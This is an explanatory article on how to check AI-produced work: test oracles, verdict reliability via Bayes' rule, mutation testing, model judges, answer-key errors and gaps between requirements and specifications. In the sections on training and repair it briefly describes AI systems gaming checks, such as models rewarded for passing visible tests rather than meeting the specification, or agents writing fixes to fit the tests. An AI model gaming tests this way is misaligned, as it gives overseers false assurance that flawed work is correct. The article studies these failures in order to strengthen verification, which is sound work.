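# Checking AI-Produced Work: Oracle Strength, Scope, Independence, Latency, Actionability and Predictive Value

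## What it means to check AI-produced work

AI systems now write programs, mathematical proofs, data analyses and research papers, and people who rely on that work need a way to find out whether it is right. A check is any procedure for doing this, such as running automatic tests, verifying a proof with a program, or having a second AI model or a person review the work. Checks differ widely in cost, speed and how strongly a pass indicates that the work is right.

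The need to check AI-produced work is most pressing in software. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the industry publisher LeadDev, in which 47 per cent said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. In the same survey, 45 per cent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

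### The parts of a check

This example is adapted from *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026). A company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises code on its own, to build a payment service. One requirement is that retrying a payment must never charge the customer twice. Retries happen routinely. If the connection times out after a shop's website sends a payment request, the website can't determine whether the charge went through, so it sends the request again. The service has to recognise the repeat and return the first result. The agent writes the service and its own tests, runs the tests, and reports that they all pass.

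Here the agent is the generator, and the payment service is the work. The specification is the written statement of what the service must do, including the line about retries. It is separate from what the company wants. Sion and April distinguish between the stakeholders' requirement, the written specification, and the assumptions about the environment in which the program will run. A program can satisfy the specification and still fail the company if the specification is badly written or an assumption about the network is false.

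The checker is the test suite. It needs evidence observed from the work, such as the service's response, the rows in its database or the text of the code. It also needs an oracle, which decides whether the observed result is correct. The checker then gives a verdict. The simplest verdict is pass or fail, but some also include reasons, the location of the fault or a counterexample.

The term "test oracle" goes back to William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a partial function from a sequence of test activities (things done to the system and responses observed) to true or false. For a program that squares numbers, the tester supplies an input i and observes an output o, and the oracle accepts if o = i². The function is partial because the oracle gives no answer for some sequences. The paper then defines soundness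 and completeness relative to a ground truth, an ideal oracle that is always right and that nobody has outside trivial cases. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and in general no oracle can be both.

Evidence and oracle can fail separately. Suppose one of the agent's tests sends the same payment twice and passes if both responses read "success". The test would miss a second charge in the database because it checks only the responses. A test that used the same input but counted the stored transactions after the retry would catch the fault.

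The standard an oracle checks against also matters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) distinguishes the model's own expectation, a written specification, and the requirement the system exists to meet. The payment agent's tests encode the agent's own expectation, which it formed by reading the specification. If it misread the line about retries, its code will pass its tests even though both are wrong.

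### The main kinds of checker

Automatic tests run the work on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are easy to repeat, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought of. Type checks work without running the program. They can confirm that the charging function receives a number, not text, for every possible input, but they don't check how many times the function runs.

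A proof checker takes a claim in a formal language, together with a proof, and accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that "a proof checker cannot be flattered". The length, polish and confidence of an argument do not affect the verdict. However, the checker does not establish whether the formal claim is the one anybody wanted to prove. To prove that the payment service never charges twice, someone must first write down in logic what counts as a retry and what the network and the database may do.

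A model judge is a language model that grades or reviews work. It can apply standards that nobody has turned into a test, such as whether an analysis answers the question, but it can misjudge work in ways that a proof checker cannot. Human reviewers can apply similar standards with more knowledge of the setting. Barr and colleagues treat the human as the final source of verdicts when no automatic oracle is adequate, since a person may know expectations and norms that are not written down. Many firms use both kinds of reviewer. In a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, 79.1 per cent of 655 firms had adopted AI tools for code review, but people still did most of the reviewing (summarised in Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*).

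The last check is what happens when the work is used, such as complaints, refunds, outages or a failed replication. These results are closest to what people care about, but they arrive late and their cause is often unclear.

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents, lists most of these checks and proposes that each declare what it verifies, what it cannot verify and how much confidence it provides. The survey warns that an agent may become overconfident when a test passes, because the test is not the full specification.

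### Four uses of a verdict

The most familiar use is to release work or block it. In Sion and April's illustration, a verifier separate from the agent examines the payment service and recommends a block. Its report contains a counterexample: a payment request, a timeout and a retry leave two transactions in the database. It also lists simultaneous retries across several copies of the service as not verified. (Sion and April wrote this report as an example. In their experiments, on three small services, the agent's finished code was correct every time.)

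A second use is repair. A "block" alone is little help for this, but the counterexample gives the agent a sequence of requests it can use to reproduce the failure and then fix it. Sion and April would give the agent the counterexample but withhold the test code, so that the agent cannot write its repair to fit the test.

A checker's verdicts can also be used to choose among candidate answers. A model can attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right grows as 1 − e^(−pk), which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives for the case of a perfect checker. At a success rate of 2 per cent, a hundred attempts contain a right answer about 86 per cent of the time, but a checker still has to pick it out. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025)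 classifies the many checkers built for this purpose by how they are trained and how they are used when the model answers.

The remaining use is training. In reinforcement learning, a checker scores a model's attempts and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* notes that automatic checks are attractive here because their scores avoid the noise of disagreement between human annotators. Those scores can still be wrong. Sion and April observe that far more programs pass a visible test suite than satisfy the specification behind it, and training on the score alone does not favour programs that satisfy the specification over those that only pass the tests.

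The use of a checker determines which of its errors do the most harm. Someone choosing among a hundred candidates can still use a checker that rejects half of the good ones, but a release gate with the same error rate would block sound software. A false pass at release lets one bad service through, while in training it rewards whatever produced the bad service, possibly thousands of times.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

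Choosing and training both require many verdicts, so each check must take little time and effort. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that many tasks are easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes many trials to fill in but only moments to check. Wei adds that preparation can widen this gap. Anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem with an answer key, or use test cases with good enough coverage to check a short program that would be tedious to read.

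Wei derives "verifier's law" from this. It states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He gives five conditions for easy checking: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a verdict takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks a solution's real quality, and the check gives a graded score that can rank solutions. He says a neural network learns most when it can take many small steps with plenty of signal in each. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It suits problems that meet all five conditions, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons.

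The law is a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured the proportion. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the field's benchmarks, but this is partly a selection effect because, as he acknowledges, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular.

Measurements show that checking is easier than solving for some tasks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how accurately language models check solutions with how accurately they solve the same problems. The advantage of checking was larger on two sets of mathematics problems, on Sudoku, and on 3SAT, a puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. The structure of Sudoku and 3SAT may explain this, since nobody knows a method that solves every large instance in polynomial time, while checking a proposed answer is quick. The paper identifies no such shortcut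 for the product of two matrices. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measures effort by counting the tool calls models make to find an answer and to verify one. Verifying took fewer calls on most of the research tasks, and the gap grew with difficulty.

Wei also names tasks where checking takes as long as doing the work, or longer. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years. Following someone else's data-processing code, he says, can take as long as writing it oneself.

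Some writers now extend that last case to software in general. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that for coding agents, contrary to the old intuition, reliably verifying an elaborate candidate is now harder than producing it, because every available checker is a proxy for what the user intends. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) argues from a practitioner's perspective that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, but an agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

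The data on firms fit this. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopt coding agents, lines of code rise by 44 per cent but resolved issues by only 13.7 per cent, and the time from submitting a change to its approval rises by 56.1 per cent. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar pattern from a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of more than 100,000 developers. Coding activity rose by as much as 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, though the release figure excludes the most autonomous agents.

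These numbers show that checking has become the slow step, but they are weaker evidence that each item has become harder to check. Once a reviewer starts on a change, the review takes 58.5 per cent longer in Chen and Stratton's data, but Kerner notes that changes have also been getting bigger.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same pressure. Agents now scan every file and every change, so fewer and fewer defects need a human to catch them, while human review costs as much as before. The paper argues that human review is already no longer worth its cost. That conclusion depends on how many defects agent reviewers miss, which can't be estimated from their speed. Evidence from Chen and Stratton's firms gives some reason to doubt it. Finished work there rose only modestly compared with the extra code submitted, and Woodruff infers that reviewers were catching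 faults and sending changes back. The working paper has no data on outages.

Wei and the Qwen Team disagree less than it seems, because Wei's quick verdicts depend on preparation that somebody has to do. Running the payment agent's test suite takes seconds. Most of the work is figuring out which retries could go wrong and what the database should contain afterwards, and the company has left that to the generator.

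### Six properties of a check

"All tests pass" could therefore be worth a great deal or almost nothing. Six properties help to tell which.

| Property | What it describes | A question about the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle strength | How much a verdict should change one's belief that the work is correct in the respect checked. | If a retry did charge the customer twice, how likely is it that one of the agent's tests would fail? |
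| Scope | The properties, inputs and conditions that the check examines. | Do the tests include two retries that reach different servers at the same moment? |
| Independence | The degree to which the checker's errors are unrelated to the generator's errors and to those of other checkers. | If the agent misunderstood what counts as a retry, do its tests contain the same misunderstanding? |
| Feedback latency | The time from finishing the work to receiving a usable verdict, including any wait in a queue. | Does the company learn of a double charge within seconds, or when a customer reads a bank statement? |
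| Actionability | How far the verdict enables its recipient to make the right correction or decision. | Does a failure come with the sequence of requests that produced the second charge? |
| Predictive validity | How well the verdict forecasts a later outcome that matters. | Of the services that passed tests like these, how many later charged someone twice? |

This list is one way to describe checks, not an established standard. The Qwen Team uses three dimensions: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Wei's five conditions include speed and low noise but not independence. Fu and colleagues group test coverage, the variety of oracles and the rate of false acceptance as "verification strength".

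The six properties also overlap. A test suite that omits simultaneous retries has a narrow scope, but anyone who takes its pass as support for the broad claim "never charges twice" could equally call it a weak oracle for that claim. Ghanem defines independence for a pair of checker and generator, so the same reviewer can be independent of one generator and share the blind spots of another.

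## Oracle strength and what a verdict tells you

Two error rates determine how strong an oracle is. The false-pass rate is the share of defective outputs that a check passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it fails. But the company with the payment service has a pass and wants to know the chance that the service is correct. Calculating that chance with Bayes' rule also requires knowing how often the generator's work is correct before anyone checks it.

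### From error rates to belief

If a generator produces 1,000 outputs, 600 correct and 400 defective, a check that passes 95 per cent of correct outputs and 30 per cent of defective ones will pass 570 correct outputs and 120 defective ones. So 83 per cent of the outputs that pass are correct (570 out of 690). If the false-pass rate drops to 5 per cent, only 20 defective outputs pass, and the share of passing outputs that are correct rises to 97 per cent (570 out of 590).

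In general, let c be the share of outputs that are correct before the check, a the false-pass rate and r the false-rejection rate. Then:

P(correct | pass) = c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a]

P(correct | fail) = cr / [cr + (1 − c)(1 − a)]

The table keeps r at 5 per cent and varies the other two.

| Correct before the check | False-pass rate | Correct after a pass | Correct after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
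| 60% | 30% | 83% | 10% |
| 60% | 5% | 97% | 7% |
| 10% | 30% | 26% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by (1 − r)/a, which is about 3 for the weaker check and 19 for the stronger one. A test suite that passes everything has a factor of 1, so a pass from it gives no information, however many tests it contains. A fail multiplies the odds by r/(1 − a), which is 0.07 for the weaker check and 0.05 for the stronger one. Cutting the false-pass rate therefore makes a pass much more informative but hardly changes what a fail means.

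The bottom half of the table shows that a good check can't fully make up for a poor generator. On hard tasks, where only one output in ten is correct, about a third of the outputs that pass even the stronger check are defective. A check's error rates also depend on the kind of work being checked. A test suite that catches nearly all of a beginner's mistakes may catch far fewer of the subtler bugs in code from a capable model.

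### The oracle problem

Low error rates require some way of knowing the right answer, and for most software nobody has an easy one. Barr and colleagues call this the test oracle problem, the difficulty of telling the desired behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be wrong. For the payment service, solving it means knowing what the database should contain after each request.

"The Oracle Problem in Software Testing" sorts oracles, the means of judging whether a program behaved correctly, into four groups. A specified oracle is based on a description of what the program should do, such as a formal model or a contract written into the code. A derived oracle is inferred from other material, such as documentation, an earlier version or other runs of the program. An implicit oracle detects behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. The fourth group is human judgement.

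Specifications are often missing or out of date in systems that change quickly, as *Perfect is the enemy of test oracle* (2023) points out, and implicit oracles catch only a few categories of bug. Sapienz, which has tested Meta's apps automatically since 2017, began with an implicit oracle, according to Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta's *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025). *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) calls this a powerful approach for testing reliability. But an oracle that checks only for crashes would miss a payment service that charges a customer twice. Catching such bugs automatically is difficult because the oracle needs information about what the software is meant to do.

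A tester who uses the previous version of a program as the oracle doesn't need to write a specification, since any change in behaviour counts as a possible fault. Harman and colleagues argue that this has led testers into a "Regression Only Trap". Tests generated this way must pass on the current version, so they can't catch a bug that it already contains. New features have no previous version to compare with. An agent that writes a new feature, runs it and records the outputs as the expected ones is in the same trap, because its tests will count any wrong outputs as correct.

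*Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names metamorphic testing and differential testing as the most influential partial oracles, methods that can judge some outputs without a full account of the correct ones. Metamorphic testing compares related runs of one program. For the payment service, a tester could run a day's orders once without retries and once with random retries, and require the two databases to match, without working out what either should contain. The test catches double charges, but a service that charges the wrong amount in both runs passes. Differential testing runs two programs that should agree, such as the new service and an older one from another supplier, and treats any disagreement as a possible bug. It can't detect a mistake that both programs make.

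### Where a verdict gets its authority

Language models have made oracles much easier to produce. A model can write the assertions in a test (the lines that compare a result with what it should be), or it can read an output and judge it directly. In either case, the expected answer may be wrong. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 peer-reviewed studies of such oracles and asked what a person would cite to defend each oracle's verdict.

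The review distinguishes seven sources. Of the studies it covers, 35 relied mainly on a description of intended behaviour, usually in ordinary language. Another 17 relied mainly on the existing code or its tests, and 17 on the model's own knowledge, with no external reference. Seven relied mainly on criteria supplied by a person, five on a separate implementation and two on an earlier version. None relied mainly on crashes and similar signals, partly because the review excluded tools in which the model contributed nothing to the oracle.

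Two assertions with the same wording can differ in authority. "The customer has one charge" might come from the company's written requirement, or from a model that ran the code and found one charge. Similarly, "LLM as a judge" describes only how someone computes the verdict. The judge may be applying a specification, a person's rubric or its own guess. In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle needed no specification. Such oracles can be used on ordinary code, which rarely has a specification, but they leave less to appeal to when somebody disputes a verdict.

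Mughal and Bilal say that their ordering of sources is conceptual and that they did not measure error rates. A bad specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested second program.

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) uses a similar idea to define six ordered Verification Autonomy Levels. Yin calls the source of the standard the "anchor".

| Level | Anchor | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
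| L0 | The model's own declaration that the work is right | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or the code, such as a required format | The output matches the rules |
| L2 | An objective source independent of the generator, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answer is correct |
| L3 | One property encoded in a system that can always decide it, such as an equation solver | Correctness, and that nothing was missed for that property |
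| L4 | A proof system covering a whole domain | The same, across the domain |
| L5 | A checker for any property at all | Impossible |

Different parts of one check can be at different levels. Yin's example is Safe, which uses the proof checker Lean to verify each step of a mathematical argument. The proof checking is at L4, but a language model writes the formal statements that Lean checks, and that part is at L0.

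Yin argues that the anchor, not the judge, determines the level. This is true by definition, because Yin defines each level by its anchor and guarantee. The claim is more interesting if it also means that a better judge can't make a verdict worth more, and Yin's experiments give this some support. In one, a checker that had handled all 42 of its own test cases correctly was attached to a system for solving mathematics problems. The language model under test passed it the wrong subproblems, and the checker judged those accurately.

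Other evidence shows that the level is a poor guide to error rates. Yin used a hand-written rule to flag diagnoses that went beyond the available evidence, then replaced it with a validated clinical score for appendicitis, which raised the check to L3. Both versions flagged the same three cases. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested their checker, Gandalf, which grades spreadsheets and presentations against criteria written by investment bankers. They kept the criteria and file access the same and changed the underlying model. Across eight models, Gandalf's F1 score, which combines how many unmet criteria it finds with how few false alarms it raises, ranged from 0.72 to 0.90. One weak model accounts for much of that spread, and the six models tested in three passes ranged from 0.85 to 0.89.

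So a judge's skill does affect how much its verdict tells you, but the anchor limits which errors skill can remove. Even a superb judge that applies a misread requirement will approve work that follows the misreading. Yin accepts that a level is not a measure of reliability. Assigning levels also takes judgement. When language models classified about 50 checking schemes by Yin's written procedure, they agreed fairly well with each other (chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 to 0.84) but less well with Yin's own classifications (0.43 to 0.55).

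### Measuring strength

Measuring the two error rates requires running the check on work whose correctness is already known. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, do this for tests of competition programs. They define fidelity as the share of accepted programs that pass a set of tests, and kill rate as the share of known faulty programs that fail it. The false-rejection rate is then one minus fidelity, and the false-pass rate is one minus the kill rate. Both numbers are necessary, because a test that rejects every program has a perfect kill rate but also rejects all the correct programs.

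Programs with known faults are rare outside competitions, so testers make their own. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on each copy. For the payment service, it might delete the line that looks up earlier requests, or change "less than" to "less than or equal". If the tests fail on 80 of 100 faulty copies, the mutation score is 80 per cent. Some changes don't affect the program's behaviour, so no test can detect them and a perfect score may be impossible. In the same way, testers can plant errors in a report or a proof and count how many a human reviewer or model judge finds.

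In *OASIs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues measure both false rejections and false passes by assertions in Java programs. Their tool generates new test cases to find correct behaviour that an assertion rejects, and uses mutation to find faults that the assertion misses. Software testers use "false positive" to mean a false rejection, while papers on model judges often use it to mean a false pass.

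A mutation score estimates the false-pass rate for faults like the planted ones. Misread requirements are harder to plant than small coding slips, and they may be the larger worry with a capable generator. The estimate is also uncertain when few faults are planted. Suppose a check catches all 20 planted faults. Even if those were a random sample of real faults, the true false-pass rate could be as high as 14 per cent, since a check with that rate would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. With the generator from the first calculation, work that passed would then have a 91 per cent chance of being correct, instead of nearly 100.

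Of the 83 studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed, only 13 used mutation analysis to check whether model-written oracles catch faults. Most compared the oracle with an existing one, which favours oracles that resemble the existing one. Thirty-eight studies reported weak or missing assertions, while 11 reported assertions so strict that they rejected correct behaviour.

Checking against an accepted program can also mislead. Liang and colleagues had two small open models write complete tests, each with an input and an expected output. On 114 problems held out from development, the models' expected outputs matched the answer agreed by three accepted programs only 28 per cent and 50 per cent of the time. Larger models would presumably do better. A common fix is to replace the model's expected output with the output of one accepted program. With this fix, a method that repeatedly altered its test inputs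 appeared to catch about 12 percentage points more faulty programs than a single attempt. When Liang and colleagues removed every test on which the other accepted programs disagreed or failed to finish, the gain fell to about 2 points.

Most of the lost gain came from inputs that broke the rules of the problem. Two reviewers examined a sample of the disputed inputs and agreed that about 94 per cent were invalid. A correct program can do anything on an invalid input, so a difference between two programs on such an input isn't evidence of a fault.

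### Why coverage is a poor substitute

Many teams report code coverage instead, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. It is quick to compute and needs no planted faults, but it measures only which code ran. The payment test that checks only for two "success" responses may run every line of the retry code. Someone could delete every assertion in a test suite without changing its coverage, though the suite would then detect little besides crashes.

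*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites earlier work that found only a weak correlation between coverage and the ability to find faults. It also cites a finding that mature test suites ran up to 51 percentage points more of the code than they checked. Low coverage is still informative, since a test can't find a fault in code it never runs. At Meta, Harman and colleagues generate tests that must each catch a planted fault that no existing test catches. The team records any added coverage but doesn't aim for it.

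Banik and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that five coding agents had submitted to 2,807 public projects, and sorted the test code by the assertions it added. They counted a file as weak if it had no assertion, or only checked that something existed, that a condition was true, that the code had made a certain call, or that the output matched a saved copy. Strong assertions compared a result with a specific value or checked for a particular error, type or content.

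By this measure, 80.2 per cent of the changes to test files had weak assertions or none. That figure probably overstates the problem, because when a change was made to an existing file, the file may already have contained good assertions. Newly created files are a fairer measure because the agent wrote everything in them. Among those, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18 per cent for OpenAI Codex to 67 per cent for Claude Code.

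An automatic pattern search did the classification based on the form of the code, and it matched human labels on 86.7 per cent of a sample. It counts "is this payment valid?" as weak even where true or false is the right thing to check, and it counts a comparison with the wrong number as strong. The agents date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the ranking may well have changed. Even with these limitations, the presence of a test file is very weak evidence that anything was checked.

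Asking for tests explicitly may lead to stronger assertions. About 25 per cent of test changes had strong assertions when the task was to fix a bug or write tests, compared with 18 per cent when it was to build a feature. Reviewers also seem to give strong assertions some credit. Pull requests that combined different kinds of strong assertion had 1.28 times the odds of acceptance, after adjusting for the agent, the size of the change and several other factors.

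### Reading the record or inspecting the result

Many model judges read only the record of an agent's run: its actions, the replies from its tools, some screenshots and its closing message. If the agent edits a document but never saves it, the run may look successful in the record. Opening the file on disk would reveal the failure.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three checkers on agents that operate ordinary software. The first was a model judge that read the record in a single pass. The second was a script that a model wrote for each task to inspect the machine afterwards. The third was the paper's own system, also called VeriCUA, which explores the application, lists what the task requires, then looks through the screen, files and databases for evidence on each requirement. An agent's statement that it has finished can prompt VeriCUA to look further but can't count as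 proof. All three checkers used the same underlying model. Each cell in the table gives the false-pass rate, followed by the share of passes that were correct.

| Environment | Judge reading the record | Generated script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% / 79.3% | 16.9% / 77.8% | 7.7% / 90.6% |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 27.9% / 68.2% | 25.9% / 70.6% | 13.9% / 80.3% |
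| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% / 42.9% | 21.7% / 50.9% | 5.4% / 77.4% |

A pass from the judge is much less likely to be correct on ScienceBoard than on OSWorld, even though the judge's false-pass rate is slightly lower on ScienceBoard. The published rates imply that the agents completed about 44 per cent of the OSWorld tasks and 24 per cent of the ScienceBoard ones. By Bayes' rule, that difference accounts for most of the gap in how reliable a pass is.

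Access to the machine isn't enough. The scripts inspected its state but did little better than the judge, and slightly worse on AndroidWorld. Sun, Yu and colleagues explain that a script written without first looking at the application can query the wrong place.

VeriCUA also gives no verdict in 18 to 30 per cent of cases, which the comparison counts as fails. Extra caution lowers the false-pass rate by itself, but it would also make a checker reject more correct work. Caution alone can't explain the improvement, because VeriCUA accepted the same share of correct runs as the judge on ScienceBoard (60 per cent) and a larger share on AndroidWorld. It accepted a smaller share only on OSWorld, 71 per cent against the judge's 75.

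Choosing among candidates gives a similar result. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) took five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks and had checkers pick the best. The choice mattered on only the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed the official tests and others had failed. A judge that scored the written record picked a passing attempt on 24 of these. Agent-as-a-Verifier, using the same model, rebuilt each attempt's final state, ran checks on it and picked a passing attempt on 30. It separates requirements that the record can settle from those that need evidence from the delivered files, and it does not accept the record as evidence for the second kind.

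The scoring rule may somewhat overstate Agent-as-a-Verifier's performance, because a task counted as a success if any of the attempts tied for first had passed, and a system with five possible verdicts produces more ties than one with fine-grained scores. The best published version of the record-reading judge, which used a different model, scored about 28. In two of the six failures, Agent-as-a-Verifier approved a bad attempt because it had compared the agent's work with files the agent itself had left behind. In two others it rejected the only good attempt because it read a clause of the task too literally, and in the last two it couldn't run the decisive check.

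The advantage of inspection shrinks when the record already contains the decisive facts. Dücker and colleagues found that a judge reading only the record erred on 11.1 per cent of the bankers' criteria, against 9.2 per cent for Gandalf, which opened the files. The record-only judge erred 5.9 per cent of the time when confirming that a particular number appeared in a spreadsheet, but 17 per cent of the time when judging how the finished pages looked. On a second set of tasks, which involved sending messages and booking appointments, the record-only judge erred on 7.6 per cent of criteria and Gandalf on 5.3. A third checker worked from a snapshot of changed files, which may not show whether an agent sent a message, and erred on 21.8 per cent.

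### When the answer key is wrong

All of these error rates assume that somebody knows the right answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with an expert's answer. The answers were converted to numbers so that no model judge would have to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right.

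After the final runs, however, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two questions did not specify a convention, so more than one number was defensible for each. A key with a single number for each question could have marked a correct answer wrong. Chandra and colleagues widened the key to accept the conventions the agents had used. That seems fair, although they changed the key after seeing the answers it would grade, and they warn that other ambiguities may remain.

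Errors in an answer key matter more as generators improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 4 per cent of problems and every wrong answer fails. If a generator is right 60 per cent of the time, about 94 per cent of the answers that fail are wrong. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, about two thirds of the answers that fail are correct. At that point, a fail is a better reason to recheck the key than to distrust the answer.

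A reference can also be too lenient. One task in the study by Sun, Chen and colleagues asked for a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector. The matrix times the vector must equal the eigenvalue times the vector. The official tests checked correctness on only one matrix of each size, because they reset the random number generator every time. One attempt passed them with a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that loses precision when the entries differ greatly in size. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the program's answer doesn't satisfy the equation. The matrix has extreme entries, around 10²³ beside numbers below one, but the task allowed them. If the checker were scored against the official result, this correct rejection would count as a mistake.

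The labels behind VeriCUA's results on recorded runs have similar problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues had another model judge cases where VeriCUA disagreed with the reference label, without revealing the source of either verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA in 63 per cent of them. Because the judge was a model, this result identifies labels for a person to re-examine but doesn't prove them wrong.

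## Scope and what a check leaves unexamined

A check can leave almost no doubt about a claim that covers very little. An AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and then proved the result correct. According to a presentation by the Lean project (2026), the theorem is that compressing any data at any level and then decompressing it returns the original, as long as the data fits within the output limit. The proof leaves almost no doubt about this for any input. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so two functions that each returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it.

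A human reviewer, by contrast, has a wide scope but is a weak oracle. Someone reading the same library could notice that files don't shrink, that the documentation is wrong, or that the project needed a different library, but could also miss any of these. Strengthening a check doesn't widen its scope, since rerunning the zlib proof a thousand times would still leave file size unexamined.

A proof can also leave the software around it unchecked. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a Lean-verified zlib, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to the passage quoted on the blog jmason.ie (2026), the application code had no memory faults in 105 million executions. The fuzzing did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs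 run on.

### From what the user wants to what happens in use

Sion and April's distinction between requirement, specification and assumptions about the environment comes from "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. A requirement in this sense concerns the world, not the machine. In Zave's summary of the paper's view, the environment "is the only thing" that matters for requirements. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which draws its definitions from the paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project.

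For the payment service, the requirement is that a customer pays once for each order. That is a fact about bank accounts. The specification might state that when two requests carry the same key, a label that the shop's website attaches to each payment, the service stores one transaction and returns the first result. The link between the two is an assumption that the website reuses the key when it retries. Sion and April write the conditions for correct development as:

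S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S

Here R is the requirement, S the specification, W the assumptions about the world and P the program, and ⊨ means "guarantees". If the website creates a new key for every retry, W is false, and the customer can pay twice even though the program satisfies S.

Sion and April divide the distance between intent and production into four gaps. A double charge could come from any of them.

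| Gap | Lies between | A fault in the payment service | Sion and April's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the company wants and the specification | The specification defines a retry as a repeat within ten minutes, but one shop resends failed payments overnight. | A person approves a list of what the checker must demonstrate. |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The program records a key only after its reply has arrived, so a lost reply leaves nothing for the retry to match. | Check the program against the specification. |
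| Evaluation | The tests the agent can see and the specification | The program ties each key to a login session instead of a user, and every visible test retries within one session. | Keep the verifier's tests from the agent. |
| Model | The assumed environment and the real one | The tests use one server, but production uses several, and their copies of the database lag by a second. | Revise the assumptions after incidents. |

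Checking against the specification can close only the conformance gap. A proof can close it for everything the specification states, while tests only narrow it because they cover a limited number of inputs. The session fault, which Sion and April planted in their experiment, is also a conformance failure, and the evaluation gap explains why nobody notices it. Keeping hidden tests from the agent narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because those tests are also a sample.

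No check against the specification, however strong, closes the other two gaps. Both concern whether the company is checking against the right thing.

### Right answers and missing answers

Suppose a model has to solve x³ = 4x. It divides both sides by x, gets x² = 4, and answers 2 and −2. A checker substitutes each answer into the original equation. Both sides equal 8 for 2 and −8 for −2, so both answers pass.

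The equation has a third solution, x = 0, which the model lost when it divided by x. Substitution can't reveal this, because the checker tries only the values it receives. To find the missing solution, the checker has to solve the equation. Moving everything to one side and factoring gives x(x − 2)(x + 2) = 0. A product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, so the solutions are exactly −2, 0 and 2. The model's answer, which passed the substitution check, fails when compared with this set.

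Yin calls this the "completeness blind spot". If C is the set of proposed answers and P(x) means that x solves the problem, the two guarantees are:

Correctness: for every c in C, P(c).

Completeness: for every x, if P(x), then x is in C.

This differs from completeness in Barr and colleagues' sense, which means that an oracle accepts all correct behaviour. Trying more values finds a missed answer only by luck. Testing every whole number from −100 to 100 would find the missing zero here, but it would miss a root at 0.37. In Yin's run of 20 mathematics problems with a sampling checker, all three false passes happened because the sample didn't include the missed answer or a gap inside a claimed range. Code review has the same limit, since confirming that five reported bugs are real doesn't show that the review found every bug.

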